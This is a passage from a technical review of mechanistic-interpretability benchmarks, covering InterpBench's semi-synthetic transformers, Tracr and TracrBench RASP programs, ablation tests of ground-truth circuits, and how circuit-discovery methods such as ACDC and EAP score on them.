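| Classify by emoji (case 36) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy averaged 86% with means and 80% with zeros across the 14 categorical tasks. It was lower on the two numerical tasks, partly because their outputs must be within 0.05 of the target, while a categorical model only has to score the right category highest.

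The result for `frac_prevs` depends heavily on that tolerance. When everything outside the circuit was replaced by its mean, accuracy was close to zero for tolerances below 0.1, 28.9% at 0.1, 84.1% at 0.25 and 98.9% at 0.5. The accuracy at 0.5 is weak evidence for the circuit, because the correct output is a fraction between 0 and 1, and a model that always returned 0.5 would be within 0.5 of it every time. If the errors were scattered around zero, some outputs would still be within 0.05 of the target, but none were. The ablation probably shifts most outputs in the same direction, in which case the circuit might still compute something close to the right fraction plus an offset.

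### Constants that swaps cannot reveal

If a component writes the same value on every input, swap tests show no effect, and only zero ablation detects it. For example, if a head outside the circuit in `pair_balance` added 0.3 to every answer, setting it to zero would make every answer wrong, so its effect would be 1.00. Categorical tasks are less sensitive to these constants because adding the same amount to every category's score doesn't change the ranking.

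Gupta and colleagues looked for signs of this in the components that mattered only under zero ablation. Most had small activations that varied little, which fits the explanation. But their example from the `frac_prevs` model, a last-layer head with a zero-ablation effect of 0.42, had an average activation norm of 1.51 with a standard deviation of 0.55. An exact constant would have a standard deviation of zero, though the head's output might vary only with position and so be the same for every input. They also say they do not understand well the role of an MLP block in case 11, which had an effect of 0.11.

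Whether a constant belongs to the circuit depends on how the circuit is defined. A constant carries no information about the input, so a description of how the model tells inputs apart can omit it, but a description of what the model needs to produce the right number must include it. Gupta and colleagues concede that the zero-ablation results may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

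However, constant outputs do not explain why accuracy falls when the components outside the circuit are mean-ablated together. Replacing constants with their averages changes nothing, whether for one component or all of them. Some of the components' outputs must therefore vary, and replacing them must affect the rest of the model.

Gupta and colleagues reply that ablating many components at once can push any model's activations off their usual distribution, and that this also happens in naturally trained models. Activations could shift this way even if the circuit is correct. Suppose a component outside the circuit writes −1 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, and a later MLP block adds the absolute value of that number to the answer. The absolute value is always 1, so swapping in the component's output from another input never changes the answer. But the component's mean output is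 0, a value it never writes, and replacing its output with 0 lowers every answer by 1. Omitting the component from the circuit is still correct, because it carries no usable information.

Another possible explanation is that components outside the circuit do a small part of the task, which would make the answer key incomplete. If eight of these components each shifted the answer by 0.03, every one of them would pass a single-component test with a tolerance of 0.05, but together they could shift the answer by 0.24. The published ablations don't distinguish the two explanations. A joint swap would distinguish them better, because it replaces every component outside the circuit with an activation that the component produces on some input. The 69 later InterpBench models were trained on swaps of several components at once, but the ablation results cover only the 16 main models.

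### Circuit components with no effect

The opposite error also occurs, where the answer key lists a component that does not seem to matter. In case 8, the model that returns its input unchanged, the effects of swapping circuit components range from 0.00 to 1.00, with quartiles of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. A circuit with two components, one with an effect of 1 and the other with no effect, has these statistics. Under zero ablation, every circuit component in this model has an effect of 0.346, so the component with no effect under swaps probably writes a constant. A discovery method that uses swaps would have no reason to include this component, but omitting it would count as a mistake under the key.

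In the spam detector in case 20, the circuit components have an effect of 1.00 under swaps and 0.22 under mean ablation, but setting any one of them to zero never changes an answer. In case 21, which extracts the unique tokens of a string, at least one circuit component also has no effect when set to zero, although every circuit component has an effect of at least 0.13 under swaps.

A toy network can reproduce most of this pattern. Suppose the circuit writes +1 if a token is spam and −1 if it is not, the token embedding adds +0.1 for spam and −0.1 otherwise, and the sign of the sum is the network's answer.

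- Swapping the circuit's output with that of an input of the other class turns the sum from 1.1 into −0.9, or the reverse, so the answer changes.
- If 22% of inputs are spam, the circuit's mean output is 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56. With this mean in place, the sum is negative for every input, and the network is wrong on the 22% that are spam.
- With the circuit's output set to zero, the embedding decides alone, and every answer is right.

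Whether the real model works like this is unknown, and an error in the evaluation could also explain the numbers. But SIIT would not rule out this mechanism, because the training swaps only heads and MLP blocks, never the embedding, and the embedding's contribution is too small to change an answer while the circuit is active. For a task that treats each token separately, the embedding could in principle hold the whole answer.

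The example also shows that the answer key can omit edges the model uses, because SIIT intervenes on components, not edges. An edge from the embedding to the output that the program lacks will lower IIA or SIIA if it changes answers, but a weaker one can remain without lowering either. ACDC and similar methods measure scores instead of answers, so they may detect the weaker edge, which would then count as a false positive.

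### Heads instead of their inputs

SIIT constrains only whole heads, so Gupta and colleagues merge each head's query, key and value inputs in both the discovered and the known circuit before scoring. In `frac_prevs`, the program sends the first MLP block's output to the head's value, but a method that reports it as an input to the key is still scored as correct. This is fair, since the trained head may really use the key, but the benchmark cannot test whether a method distinguishes the inputs that determine where a head attends from those it copies.

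The limit affects fewer components than one might expect. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, count 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits that come from RASP programs. Of these components, 120 are MLP blocks and 43 are heads. The average circuit has 1.94 components, and the largest has 10. (They treat two of the 86 InterpBench models as IOI models, where Gupta and colleagues count one.)

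Merging the inputs also makes many of these circuits identical. For example, programs that square or cube each number need only one MLP block. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* excluded 48 InterpBench models because, after the merge, they had the same circuits as 8 others. The 83 working models that come from programs therefore contain at most 35 different circuits. A method that does well on one model has a good chance of doing well on others with the same circuit.

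Khan and colleagues label each component by its function, such as "indicator" for the MLP block that marks the x's in `frac_prevs` and "aggregator" for the head that averages them. They derived the labels by tracing each trained component back to the variable it stands for in the RASP program, so a label is correct only if the trained component does the program's step. IIA is good evidence that the component's output has the right effect on the model's output, but does not show that the component computes it from the same inputs as the program.

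### Whether only one circuit fits

All these checks test whether the built-in circuit fits the model, but not whether another circuit would fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined that question in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to test every candidate circuit.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" first examines a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Running every subnetwork by itself, with all other neurons and connections removed, revealed 85 that made no errors. Each of these circuits could be read as a series of logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways. Many of these readings come from different choices of where to divide a neuron's activations into "true" and "false". For example, a neuron that adds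 the two inputs has the value 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if the cut is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the cut is between 1 and 2.

The opposite approach starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry its variables, which is closer to how SIIT works. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR on the same network and found 159 placements with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. A perfect IIA therefore does not identify a unique algorithm or a unique placement.

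When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone, but they couldn't enumerate the circuits in the earlier layers.

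These results matter more for what an InterpBench circuit computes than for where it is. Méloux and colleagues trained their networks without constraining the internals, and IIA does not test neurons outside the placement. Their paper suggests a stricter criterion that requires a causal justification for leaving components out of an explanation. SIIT partly provides this justification. If a rival circuit omits a component whose swap changes the answer, testing the rival with interchange interventions means swapping that component. The answer will then change unless other swapped components cancel the effect. Barring such cancellation, a faithful circuit must include every component that has an effect when swapped. It can also include components that have no effect, but the smallest faithful circuit is unique.

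This argument holds only for whole heads and MLP blocks. Inside an aligned MLP block, many subsets of neurons might perform the computation, as in the XOR network. The argument also doesn't determine which algorithm the model uses, since a different program with the same dependencies might also reach a perfect IIA. It also assumes that activations are swapped, and the results for case 20 show that the conclusion can change when they are set to zero instead.

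*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is wrong to assume a trained language model has a single correct mechanism for a task. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for subgraphs that do the IOI task when every other edge carries zero, with a penalty for reusing edges from a subgraph they had already found. Two of the subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, always preferred the correct name but shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the distinct edges in the two. Chen and colleagues think their subgraphs coexist during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation.

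The evidence for that last step is less clear. When they removed the edges of the first subgraph, the rest of the model chose the right name only 46.2% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The rest still contained 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in the second subgraph. Either the second subgraph depends heavily on the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the many edges outside it interfere with it when they are active. As evidence against the first possibility, Chen and colleagues offer a subgraph with only three edges, none of which is indispensable.

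They name Tracr and InterpBench as examples of tests that assume a single correct mechanism. This is a fair description of the scoring but a weaker criticism of the models, because SIIT, unlike ordinary training, penalises any contribution from outside the chosen circuit. However, their search relies on zero ablation, the test on which the InterpBench circuits do worst, so it might find rival circuits in some InterpBench models. The spam detector is an obvious candidate.

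### What "ground truth" can mean

The circuit in a compiled model is known because the compiler wrote the weights to carry out the program's steps. In a semi-synthetic model, the program is only a target, and the evidence that the network follows it comes from experiments. These show only that, on inputs from the task's distribution, swapping a component in the circuit changes the answer as the program predicts, and swapping any other component almost never changes it. That is enough to score a method that searches for whole components with swaps. But if a method uses zeros instead and reports one of the heads outside the circuit in `pair_balance`, it has found a real effect, and the score should not count that as an error.

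Sun and Toneva instead define ground truth as the program that a whole family of networks shares, regardless of which heads carry it out in any one network. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. This avoids the problem of several valid locations, but it cannot provide the edge labels that circuit discovery needs. They also warn that alignment with a proposed algorithm is necessary but not sufficient for a network to implement it.

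Mathematical proof is stronger than any set of ablations, but it can leave open which circuit the model uses. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reviews two uses of proof. Gross and colleagues use a mechanistic explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Hadad and colleagues use neural network verification to find minimal circuits that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs, even when activations outside the circuit change within set limits. Both methods currently work only on small models. Both also certify behaviour, so two different circuits in the same network could each pass.

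## Producing ground-truth programs in number with language models

Nearly every test model described so far began as a RASP program. Compilers and training scripts run automatically, but each new circuit needs a new program, and until 2024 researchers wrote most of these by hand.

### Why programs are scarce

RASP programs are slow to write because the language rules out the usual ways of solving a problem. A Python programmer can sort a list by repeatedly comparing and exchanging elements. RASP has no such loops, so `sort_unique` counts how many elements are smaller than each one.

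Even this needs a trick when the list contains duplicates. In the list 3, 1, 3, both 3s have one smaller element, so both would move to position 1 and leave position 2 empty. The standard program breaks the tie by adding a small fraction of each element's position to its value. With a fraction of 0.1, the list becomes 3.0, 1.1, 3.2, the counts of smaller elements are 1, 0 and 2, and the program returns 1, 3, 3. Someone who knows how to sort in Python might not think of any of these steps.

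Thurnherr and Scheurer attribute the limited use of Tracr to the effort of writing RASP programs by hand, and tried to have language models write them instead. Their work produced TracrBench, a set of 121 RASP programs with their compiled transformers.

### The prompt

TracrBench covers 121 simple algorithms, mostly picked by hand from ideas suggested by language models. The prompt for each algorithm contains a one-line description and an example input with its output. One task, for example, is to replace each element with the parity of its position, so that 5, 5, 5, 5 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. The prompt also explains RASP's five main operations, includes the source code that defines them, and gives up to 20 finished programs as examples. The language model has to restate the task, write a plan, and check the plan against the source code before writing the program.

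Some of the prompt's rules exist only because of Tracr. For example, the model must not use one of RASP's built-in functions, because programs that contain it do not compile. Another rule affects which circuits result, because it tells the model to use attention to move single elements or to count them, but not to average several. A model that follows this advice will not write a program like `frac_prevs`, whose only working head averages over all earlier positions.

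The prompt also has a mistake in its sample answer, a program that finds the largest element. The program tries to get the length of the sequence by applying Python's `len` function to each element, which never returns that length and raises an error when the elements are numbers. The sample would therefore fail the first check that the model's own programs had to pass. Nobody has measured how much this lowered the results, though the 20 working examples in the longest prompt probably made up for some of it.

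### Five checks

Thurnherr and Scheurer accept a program only if it passes five steps.

1. The program runs without errors.
2. It gives the right output on 1,000 random lists of up to 10 elements. A Python function, written by hand for each task, supplies the right answers.
3. It passes Tracr's built-in validator, which rejects some programs that Tracr would compile into a transformer that behaves differently.
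4. It compiles into transformer weights.
5. The compiled transformer gives the right output on the same 1,000 lists.

Steps 3 to 5 are necessary because a correct program can still fail to produce a working transformer. For example, the compiler also handles values that no input produces, so a program that divides by a variable that is never zero in practice can pass the first two steps and then cause a division by zero in step 4.

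A model gets up to five attempts at each task, each from scratch, and the task counts as solved if any attempt passes all five steps. If each independent attempt had a 30% chance of success, allowing five would raise the chance of solving the task to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Retrying is legitimate here because the goal is to obtain working programs and the checks can reject failures automatically.

The checks are only as reliable as the Python functions they use. One program in Thurnherr and Scheurer's paper tests whether each element is prime by trying every divisor from 2 up to, but not including, half the number. This leaves no divisors to try for 4, so the program reports that 4 is prime. Step 2 would catch this only if 4 appeared in the test lists and the reference function did not make the same mistake. The error doesn't change the ground-truth circuit, which is one MLP block that looks up each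 token in a table, whether or not every entry is correct.

A more serious gap for circuit discovery is that the five steps test only what a program returns, not how it works. A program could count the tokens, multiply the count by zero, add the result to the answer and still pass every step. The components that do the counting would then be in the answer key although they have no effect. For the finished dataset, Thurnherr and Scheurer also checked the programs by hand, which should remove obvious cases.

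### Results with the models of 2024

A preview version of GPT-4 wrote 49 of the 121 programs correctly, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the other 72. They set 20 programs aside as examples for the prompt and tested several models on the remaining 101. GPT-4-turbo did best with all 20 examples in the prompt, solving 57 tasks (56%). Claude 3 Opus solved 46% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45%. Fewer examples gave worse results.

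As a baseline, GPT-4-turbo wrote ordinary Python programs for the same tasks and got 96% right, so it understood nearly all the algorithms. Thurnherr and Scheurer suggest that RASP is hard because it is rare in the models' training data. But Python also allows loops, and solutions without loops may be harder to find in any language. Asking for Python programs that obey RASP's restrictions would help separate the two explanations.

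Most of the programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, but the longest uses 43, and the largest compiled transformer has 2.7 million parameters. Because the programs vary so much in size, Thurnherr and Scheurer also calculated a score that weights each task by the number of RASP functions in its program. For example, if three programs have 4, 6 and 30 functions and a model writes only the two short ones correctly, its pass rate is 67% but its weighted score is 10/40, or 0.25.

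GPT-4o had the highest weighted score, 0.31, and GPT-4-turbo scored 0.29. Given GPT-4-turbo's pass rate of 56%, its score implies that the programs it got wrong were on average about three times as long as those it got right. The number of RASP functions was a better guide to difficulty than the number of lines. The prime checker, for example, has several lines of ordinary Python but only one RASP operation on the tokens.

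These figures are for models from the first half of 2024 and don't show what later models can do. Thurnherr and Scheurer expected the limits to shrink as models improved. In 2024, language models already saved a good deal of work on short programs, but people still had to write most of the long ones, which have more interesting circuits.

### Where the InterpBench programs come from

InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues, contains 85 models based on RASP programs. They generated 26 of the programs by prompting GPT-4 with a few examples and took the other 59 from TracrBench. The 16 main models all use programs written by GPT-4.

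The program that removes repeated neighbours appears among both the 16 main models and the 69 later ones, so there are 84 different programs. This probably explains why later papers count 84 program-based models. Another program, `frac_prevs`, appears twice on purpose because it also has a version for longer inputs.

The GPT-4 prompts produced many tasks about words, such as detecting spam, abbreviating words or alternating the case of their letters, while the TracrBench programs are mostly about numbers. This difference matters less than it seems, because a transformer receives each word as a single token, without access to its letters. A model that reverses the spelling of each word looks up the answer for each token, just as a model that cubes each number does.

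### How varied the tasks are

The tasks differ in whether the model must move information between positions. Cubing each number needs only the token at that position, so an MLP block can do it alone. Counting how often a token occurs requires attention, because the answer depends on tokens at other positions.

The table sorts the tasks by their published descriptions. A task counts as "single position" if each output depends only on its position and the token there. A few descriptions are ambiguous, so the numbers could be off by two or three.

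| Source | Tasks | Single position | Between positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 prompts, main InterpBench models | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4 prompts, later InterpBench models | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| TracrBench programs in InterpBench | 59 | 44 | 15 |
| TracrBench's published list of tasks | 101 | 51 | 50 |

About 56 of the 84 different InterpBench programs transform each token on its own. These programs include nine trigonometric and hyperbolic functions, several tests for properties such as being prime or a perfect square, and many simple operations such as adding one or doubling. Only about 28 programs move information between positions. The outputs also lack variety. All but three of the 85 models choose from a fixed set of categories, even for computing a square root, where each possible answer is its own category.

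About half of the tasks on TracrBench's list need information from other positions, but only a quarter of the TracrBench programs in InterpBench do. InterpBench lacks TracrBench's programs for sorting a list, ranking its elements, finding its median and checking whether it is a palindrome.

A likely reason is that strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) works better on the simple tasks. Gupta and colleagues publish the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of each later model. Of the 15 TracrBench tasks that move information between positions, 12 ended slightly below 100% IIA, compared with 8 of the 44 single-position tasks. All three TracrBench models that made mistakes on ordinary inputs had to move information between positions.

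The training objective is also much easier to meet when the circuit is a single MLP block. Suppose the program squares each number, the base input is 3 and the source input is 5. Replacing the block's output on the base with its output on the source should make the model return 25, the right answer for the source. The IIT loss is therefore almost the same as the ordinary task loss, except that it also requires that nothing else in the model, such as the embedding of the 3, interferes with the answer. In a circuit with several steps, a swap produces a mixture of two inputs that never occurs in normal operation, so the model has to learn the intermediate variable as well.

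### What the simple tasks do to a test

Most of the circuits are very small because they solve single-position tasks. Khan and colleagues counted 163 components in the 84 program-based circuits. If each of the 56 single-position programs needs one MLP block, the other 28 have 107 components in total, or nearly four each, so the overall average of 1.94 is not typical of either group.

A transformer with two layers and four heads per layer has 54 edges if each head has one input instead of three. The circuit of a single-position task has two of these edges, one from the token embedding to an MLP block and one from that block to the output.

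A method can do well on this circuit without examining the model. Suppose it always gives the same high score to the four edges that connect the embedding to an MLP block or an MLP block to the output, and zero to the other 50. These four include both circuit edges and two wrong ones. Each circuit edge ranks above 50 of the 52 wrong edges and ties with the other two, so the edge AUROC is 51/52, or about 0.98.

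This rule would fail on any task that needs attention, so an average over all the models would reveal the problem. But a real method could have the same weakness to a lesser degree. If it finds MLP blocks reliably but often misses heads, its average will still look good when two thirds of the tasks need no heads. Most of the circuits that researchers have studied in language models do rely on attention heads, and the hand-found IOI circuit in GPT-2 small consists entirely of them.

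The small number of circuit edges also makes individual scores erratic. With two circuit edges, missing one entirely lowers a method's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) by up to 0.5. If the method ranks one edge first and places the other behind 10 of the 52 wrong edges, its AUROC is 1 − (10/52)/2, or 0.90. With 20 circuit edges, the same mistake on one edge would lower the AUROC by about a tenth as much.

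The simple tasks show whether a method can reject heads that are active but irrelevant, which the empty layers of compiled models cannot test. But a second task of this kind adds little, because sine, cube and "is it prime" all have the same circuit. Most of these tasks are probably among the 56 InterpBench models that *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reduced to 8 different circuits.

### Thirty more candidates

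To get more labelled circuits for its method to learn from, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* tried to add models for 30 more TracrBench tasks and kept 8. It loaded each trained model from its saved weights and checked whether the model reproduced the program's behaviour on inputs not seen in training. This check rejected 21 candidates, and one more program did not compile within the time limit.

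The 21 failures most likely came from the training or the settings, because TracrBench's programs had already passed its five checks as compiled transformers. If the candidates came mainly from the TracrBench tasks that InterpBench had left out, most candidates probably moved information between positions, which would help to explain the low success rate. For these tasks, using a language model to write more RASP would not fix the shortage of programs that SIIT can train.

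The 8 new models also added less variety than their number suggests. To keep similar models from appearing in both the training set and the test set, the developers put two models in the same group if any of the following was true:

- their programs were identical apart from names and literal values;
- their programs had the same structure;
- a program analysis proved that they always behave identically;
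- their circuits were equal after merging the inputs of each head;
- their circuits had the same shape, with components of the same kinds in the same roles.

After groups that shared a model were merged, the 91 working models (83 from InterpBench and 8 new) fell into only 23 groups. Six of the new models joined groups that already contained InterpBench models, and five of those six joined the same group, whose circuits have one to three edges. At most two of the new models started a group of their own.

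The number of groups is a better measure of a benchmark's size than the number of models, although the five rules are only one possible definition of similarity. For the final test, the developers used 16 models, each from a different group. Their circuits had a median of 18 edges and a maximum of 66, counted before merging. Choosing one model per group keeps the single-position tasks from dominating the average, but it leaves only 16 test cases.

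### Random programs

Test programs don't have to do anything useful, so a simple algorithm can generate many of them without a language model. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) did this in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* to train a decompiler, a network that takes the weights of a compiled transformer and outputs the program it was compiled from. According to Thurnherr and Scheurer, Langosco and colleagues also generated random programs for this purpose.

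Thurnherr and Riesen's algorithm keeps a pool of available variables, which initially contains only the tokens and their positions. It repeatedly picks one of RASP's five operations, with probabilities based on how often people use each one, fills its inputs with suitable variables from the pool, and adds the result to the pool as a new variable. After a set number of steps, the algorithm starts removing variables from the pool once it has used them. Most operations take several inputs and return one output, so the pool shrinks until a single variable is left, which becomes the program's output.

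For example, the algorithm might build a selector that marks equal tokens, count the marks in each row, and add the count to the position. On "hello", the counts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 and the positions are 0 to 4, so the program returns 1, 2, 4, 5, 5. The program is valid and has a known circuit, but it has no obvious purpose.

Thurnherr and Riesen then filtered out programs that crashed the compiler or averaged numbers over several positions in a way that Tracr does not compile correctly. They also removed programs that combine two variables more than twice, because these can take minutes to compile instead of less than a second, and limited the length to 15 lines. About 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines remained, over 4,000 times as many as in TracrBench.

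On 1,000 new random programs, 26% of the decompiler's outputs matched the original program exactly, and 73% behaved the same way as the original. The test was probably easier than these figures suggest, because some of the test programs had probably appeared in the training data. Both sets came from the same generator, and in a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs on 1,000 inputs as at least one other program in the dataset, and about 5% were exact copies. Thurnherr and Riesen do not describe grouping related programs to prevent this overlap.

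Random programs are useful tests of circuit discovery because they are available in almost any number and, at 5 to 12 operations each, are longer than the single-position tasks. They also avoid the bias of lists that people or language models compile, which tend to contain operations with familiar names.

The main drawback of randomly generated programs is that they have no intended purpose. Thurnherr and Riesen say that a person may need several minutes to work out what even a short one computes, and Thurnherr and Scheurer object that such programs do not correspond to realistic algorithms. This matters a lot for testing whether a method can explain a model in words, but less for testing circuit discovery, where scoring requires only the list of edges.

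A bigger problem for circuit discovery is that random programs can contain steps that never affect the output. Suppose a program counts the tokens equal to the current one, then returns 1 if the count is above zero and 0 otherwise. Every token equals itself, so the program always returns 1. The answer key includes the head that does the counting, but swapping in its output from another input never changes the answer. The generator ensures that every variable feeds into the output, but not that every variable affects it. A further filter could intervene on each step of the program and reject programs in which some step has no effect. This would not make the test circular, as intervening on the finished network would, because the filter checks the program rather than the weights.

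Generating programs at random also does not shorten the training of semi-synthetic models. A compiled transformer takes seconds to produce, while the main InterpBench models each took between one and eight hours to train. At one hour each, 533,000 models would take a single GPU about 61 years, not counting failed runs. Decompilers can use that many random programs because they read compiled weights, which are much simpler than trained ones. Thurnherr and Riesen list this difference as one of the main obstacles to practical use. They suggest continuing the training on compressed Tracr models, whose weights are closer to those of trained networks.

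Gupta and colleagues propose to get more test models from the existing programs by training each transformer to carry out several circuits. The 84 programs form 3,486 pairs, so even two circuits per model would allow thousands of possible models. These models would test whether a method can find one circuit when the same network contains another. They would not add new kinds of circuit, and pairs of single-position tasks would still involve few heads.

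## How discovery methods score on semi-synthetic models

InterpBench's semi-synthetic transformers are trained networks with labelled circuits, so researchers can count how many circuit edges a discovery method finds. Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on its 16 main models: ACDC, node and edge subnetwork probing (SP), edge attribution patching (EAP), and EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). ACDC and EAP-IG did best, and plain EAP did much worse than the others. EAP scored far better in a later test on similar models, so the ranking depends partly on how researchers run and score the methods.

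### The five-method experiment

Each method needs a measure of how far an intervention moves the model's output. For ACDC and both versions of SP, Gupta and colleagues used the KL divergence on the 14 categorical tasks and the L2 distance on the two numerical ones. For EAP and EAP-IG, they used cross-entropy and mean absolute error instead.

Varying each method's threshold or size penalty then gave its ROC curve. SP trained its masks for 3,000 epochs, and EAP-IG averaged gradients over 10 points.

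Before scoring, Gupta and colleagues merged each head's query, key and value inputs into one, because training defines the circuit only at the level of whole heads. In a model with two layers of four heads, this reduces the graph from 110 edges to 54.

Merging the edges into a head's query, key and value inputs removes the penalty for picking the wrong input of the right head. It also makes a method with noisy scores more likely to wrongly keep a connection into a head than one into an MLP block. If a method wrongly keeps each edge outside the circuit with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, then after merging it wrongly keeps a connection into a head with a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, while the rate for MLP blocks stays at 10%.

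### What the statistics support

The table compares the methods' edge AUROCs over the 16 models. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen score of the first method is higher than a randomly chosen score of the second, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 means no difference. Gupta and colleagues call a value small from 0.56, medium from 0.64 and large from 0.71.

| Comparison | p-value | Effect size |
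|---|---|---|
| ACDC over EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| ACDC over node SP | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| ACDC over EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| ACDC over edge SP | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP-IG over EAP | 0.0006 | 0.889 |
| Edge SP over node SP | 0.016 | 0.645 |

ACDC's lead over edge SP is statistically significant, but its effect size is below the paper's threshold for "small". Its lead over EAP-IG has a slightly larger effect size but is not significant. These results look contradictory because Gupta and colleagues say they used the Mann–Whitney U test, in which the effect size almost completely determines the p-value. The test treats the two sets of scores as unrelated samples, and with 16 scores per method, an effect size of 0.541 gives a p-value of about 0.7.

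The published p-values fit a different test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods model by model. With 16 models, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns of wins and losses, so exact p-values are multiples of 1/65,536, as several of the published values are. The p-value for edge SP against EAP, 0.000031, is 2/65,536, the lowest the test can give, and it occurs only if one method wins on all 16 models.

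If this reading is right, ACDC beats edge SP fairly consistently but by very little. For example, a lead of 0.01 on most models would be significant in a paired test, but it would hardly affect the effect size if scores vary much more than that between models. The evidence for even this small lead is weak, because five methods form ten pairs, and a standard correction (dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 10) requires a p-value below 0.005.

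The large gap between ACDC and node SP seems to come mostly from having to convert node SP's components into edges. Edge SP needs no conversion, and ACDC's effect size against it is only 0.541, compared with 0.742 against node SP. Earlier tests on hand-found circuits had not clearly separated ACDC from node SP. InterpBench does, but this result is stronger evidence about the form of node SP's output than about learned masks in general.

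Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. The test supports the weaker claim that 16 models are too few to tell the two methods apart. Gupta and colleagues don't explain why ACDC did worse than every method except EAP on case 33, which checks whether each token's length is odd or even. The circuit of a single-position task is tiny, so one misranked edge might be enough to cause this result.

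### Why plain EAP did badly

Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the trained models. They suggest that the gradients are small because training continued until interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and its strict counterpart (SIIA) both reached 100%. Small gradients could explain why SP and EAP do worse than ACDC, which doesn't use gradients. A small example shows how they would make EAP less accurate.

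Suppose a model chooses between two categories, and d is the score of the correct category minus the score of the other. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Suppose d is 10 on the clean prompt, so the model is almost certain of the right answer, and −10 on the corrupted prompt, and a single edge accounts for the whole difference.

- The true effect of corrupting the edge is a rise in the loss from nearly 0 to 10.
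- EAP uses the gradient at d = 10, which is about −0.000045, and multiplies it by the change in d, −20. Its estimate is 0.0009.
- EAP-IG with ten steps uses the gradients at d = −8, −6 and so on up to 10. Their average is −0.45, so its estimate is 9.0.

EAP-IG does better because some of its points lie where the model is unsure or wrong and the loss is steep. But its straight path between the two prompts can still cross long stretches where the loss is flat. To avoid these, Seth and colleagues' variant, EAP-GP, builds its path step by step from the model's gradients, and it takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG.

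Small gradients shrink an edge's score by different factors on different prompts. The gradient is about 100 times larger when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 than when it gives 0.9999, so a few prompts on which the model is less certain can dominate an edge's average score. If small gradients shrank every edge's score by the same factor, AUROC would not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

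The two numerical tasks have a different problem. The gradient of the absolute error with respect to the output is 1 if the output is slightly too high and −1 if it is slightly too low. Suppose the correct answer is 0.5 on two prompts, the model returns 0.5003 and 0.4998, and corrupting an edge lowers each output by 0.25. EAP scores the edge −0.25 on the first prompt and 0.25 on the second, which average to zero, although the error rises by about 0.25 both times. With ten steps, EAP-IG gives 0.2 and 0.25, because the output is below the correct answer at nearly all of the points where it computes the gradient.

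The small-gradient explanation is plausible, but Gupta and colleagues report no test of it, such as stopping the training earlier to see whether EAP improves. It also fits SP less well, since edge SP relies on gradients too and nearly matched ACDC. Perhaps edge SP did well because its masks blend in corrupted activations during training, which moves the model away from the flat region.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* provides evidence against the idea that small gradients make EAP inaccurate. It reruns all five methods on 16 semi-synthetic models, 15 of them from InterpBench. These models were trained to 100% or nearly 100% IIA and SIIA, so their gradients should be small. Yet EAP had a median edge AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.979 for ACDC, 0.975 for EAP-IG and 0.855 for edge SP. EAP's mean was lower, at 0.896, so it probably did badly on a few models and well on most.

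The two studies use different models and turn scores into circuits differently. The rerun used validation models to decide, for each method, whether to rank edges by raw or absolute scores. An edge with a large negative score ranks near the top by absolute score and at the bottom by raw score, so this choice might matter a lot for EAP. Small gradients may still explain why EAP fails on particular models, but they do not make it fail on semi-synthetic models in general.

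### Compiled and semi-synthetic versions of the same task

Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC on the compiled versions of the 16 main models. ACDC's AUROC was at least as high on the compiled model as on the semi-synthetic one in almost all cases for components and in 11 of 16 cases for edges. They take this as a sign that circuits in semi-synthetic models are harder to find.

This is expected, because ACDC has to separate small effects from large ones in a semi-synthetic model, but only zero effects from nonzero ones in a compiled model.

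However, the edge result is fairly weak evidence. If neither version were harder, the compiled model would win at least 11 of 16 cases about 10% of the time by chance, and the 11 cases include ties. One possible explanation for the five exceptions is that ACDC misses position edges in compiled models unless researchers randomise the positions, while a trained head might also use information that varies with the input.

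### Learning to find circuits from labelled models

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* introduces Graph Circuit Learning, which trains a neural network on models with known circuits and then uses it to predict the circuits of models outside its training set. The usual methods start from scratch on every model.

For every edge, the network receives six vectors:

- the sender's activation on the clean prompt;
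- the sender's activation on the corrupted prompt;
- the gradient of a loss at the receiving component;
- the clean signal that the edge delivers;
- the corrupted signal that the edge delivers;
- the gradient carried back along the edge to the sender.

EAP's score is the difference between the two delivered signals multiplied by the gradient at the receiver, so the network has the information needed to reproduce EAP and could learn to improve on it.

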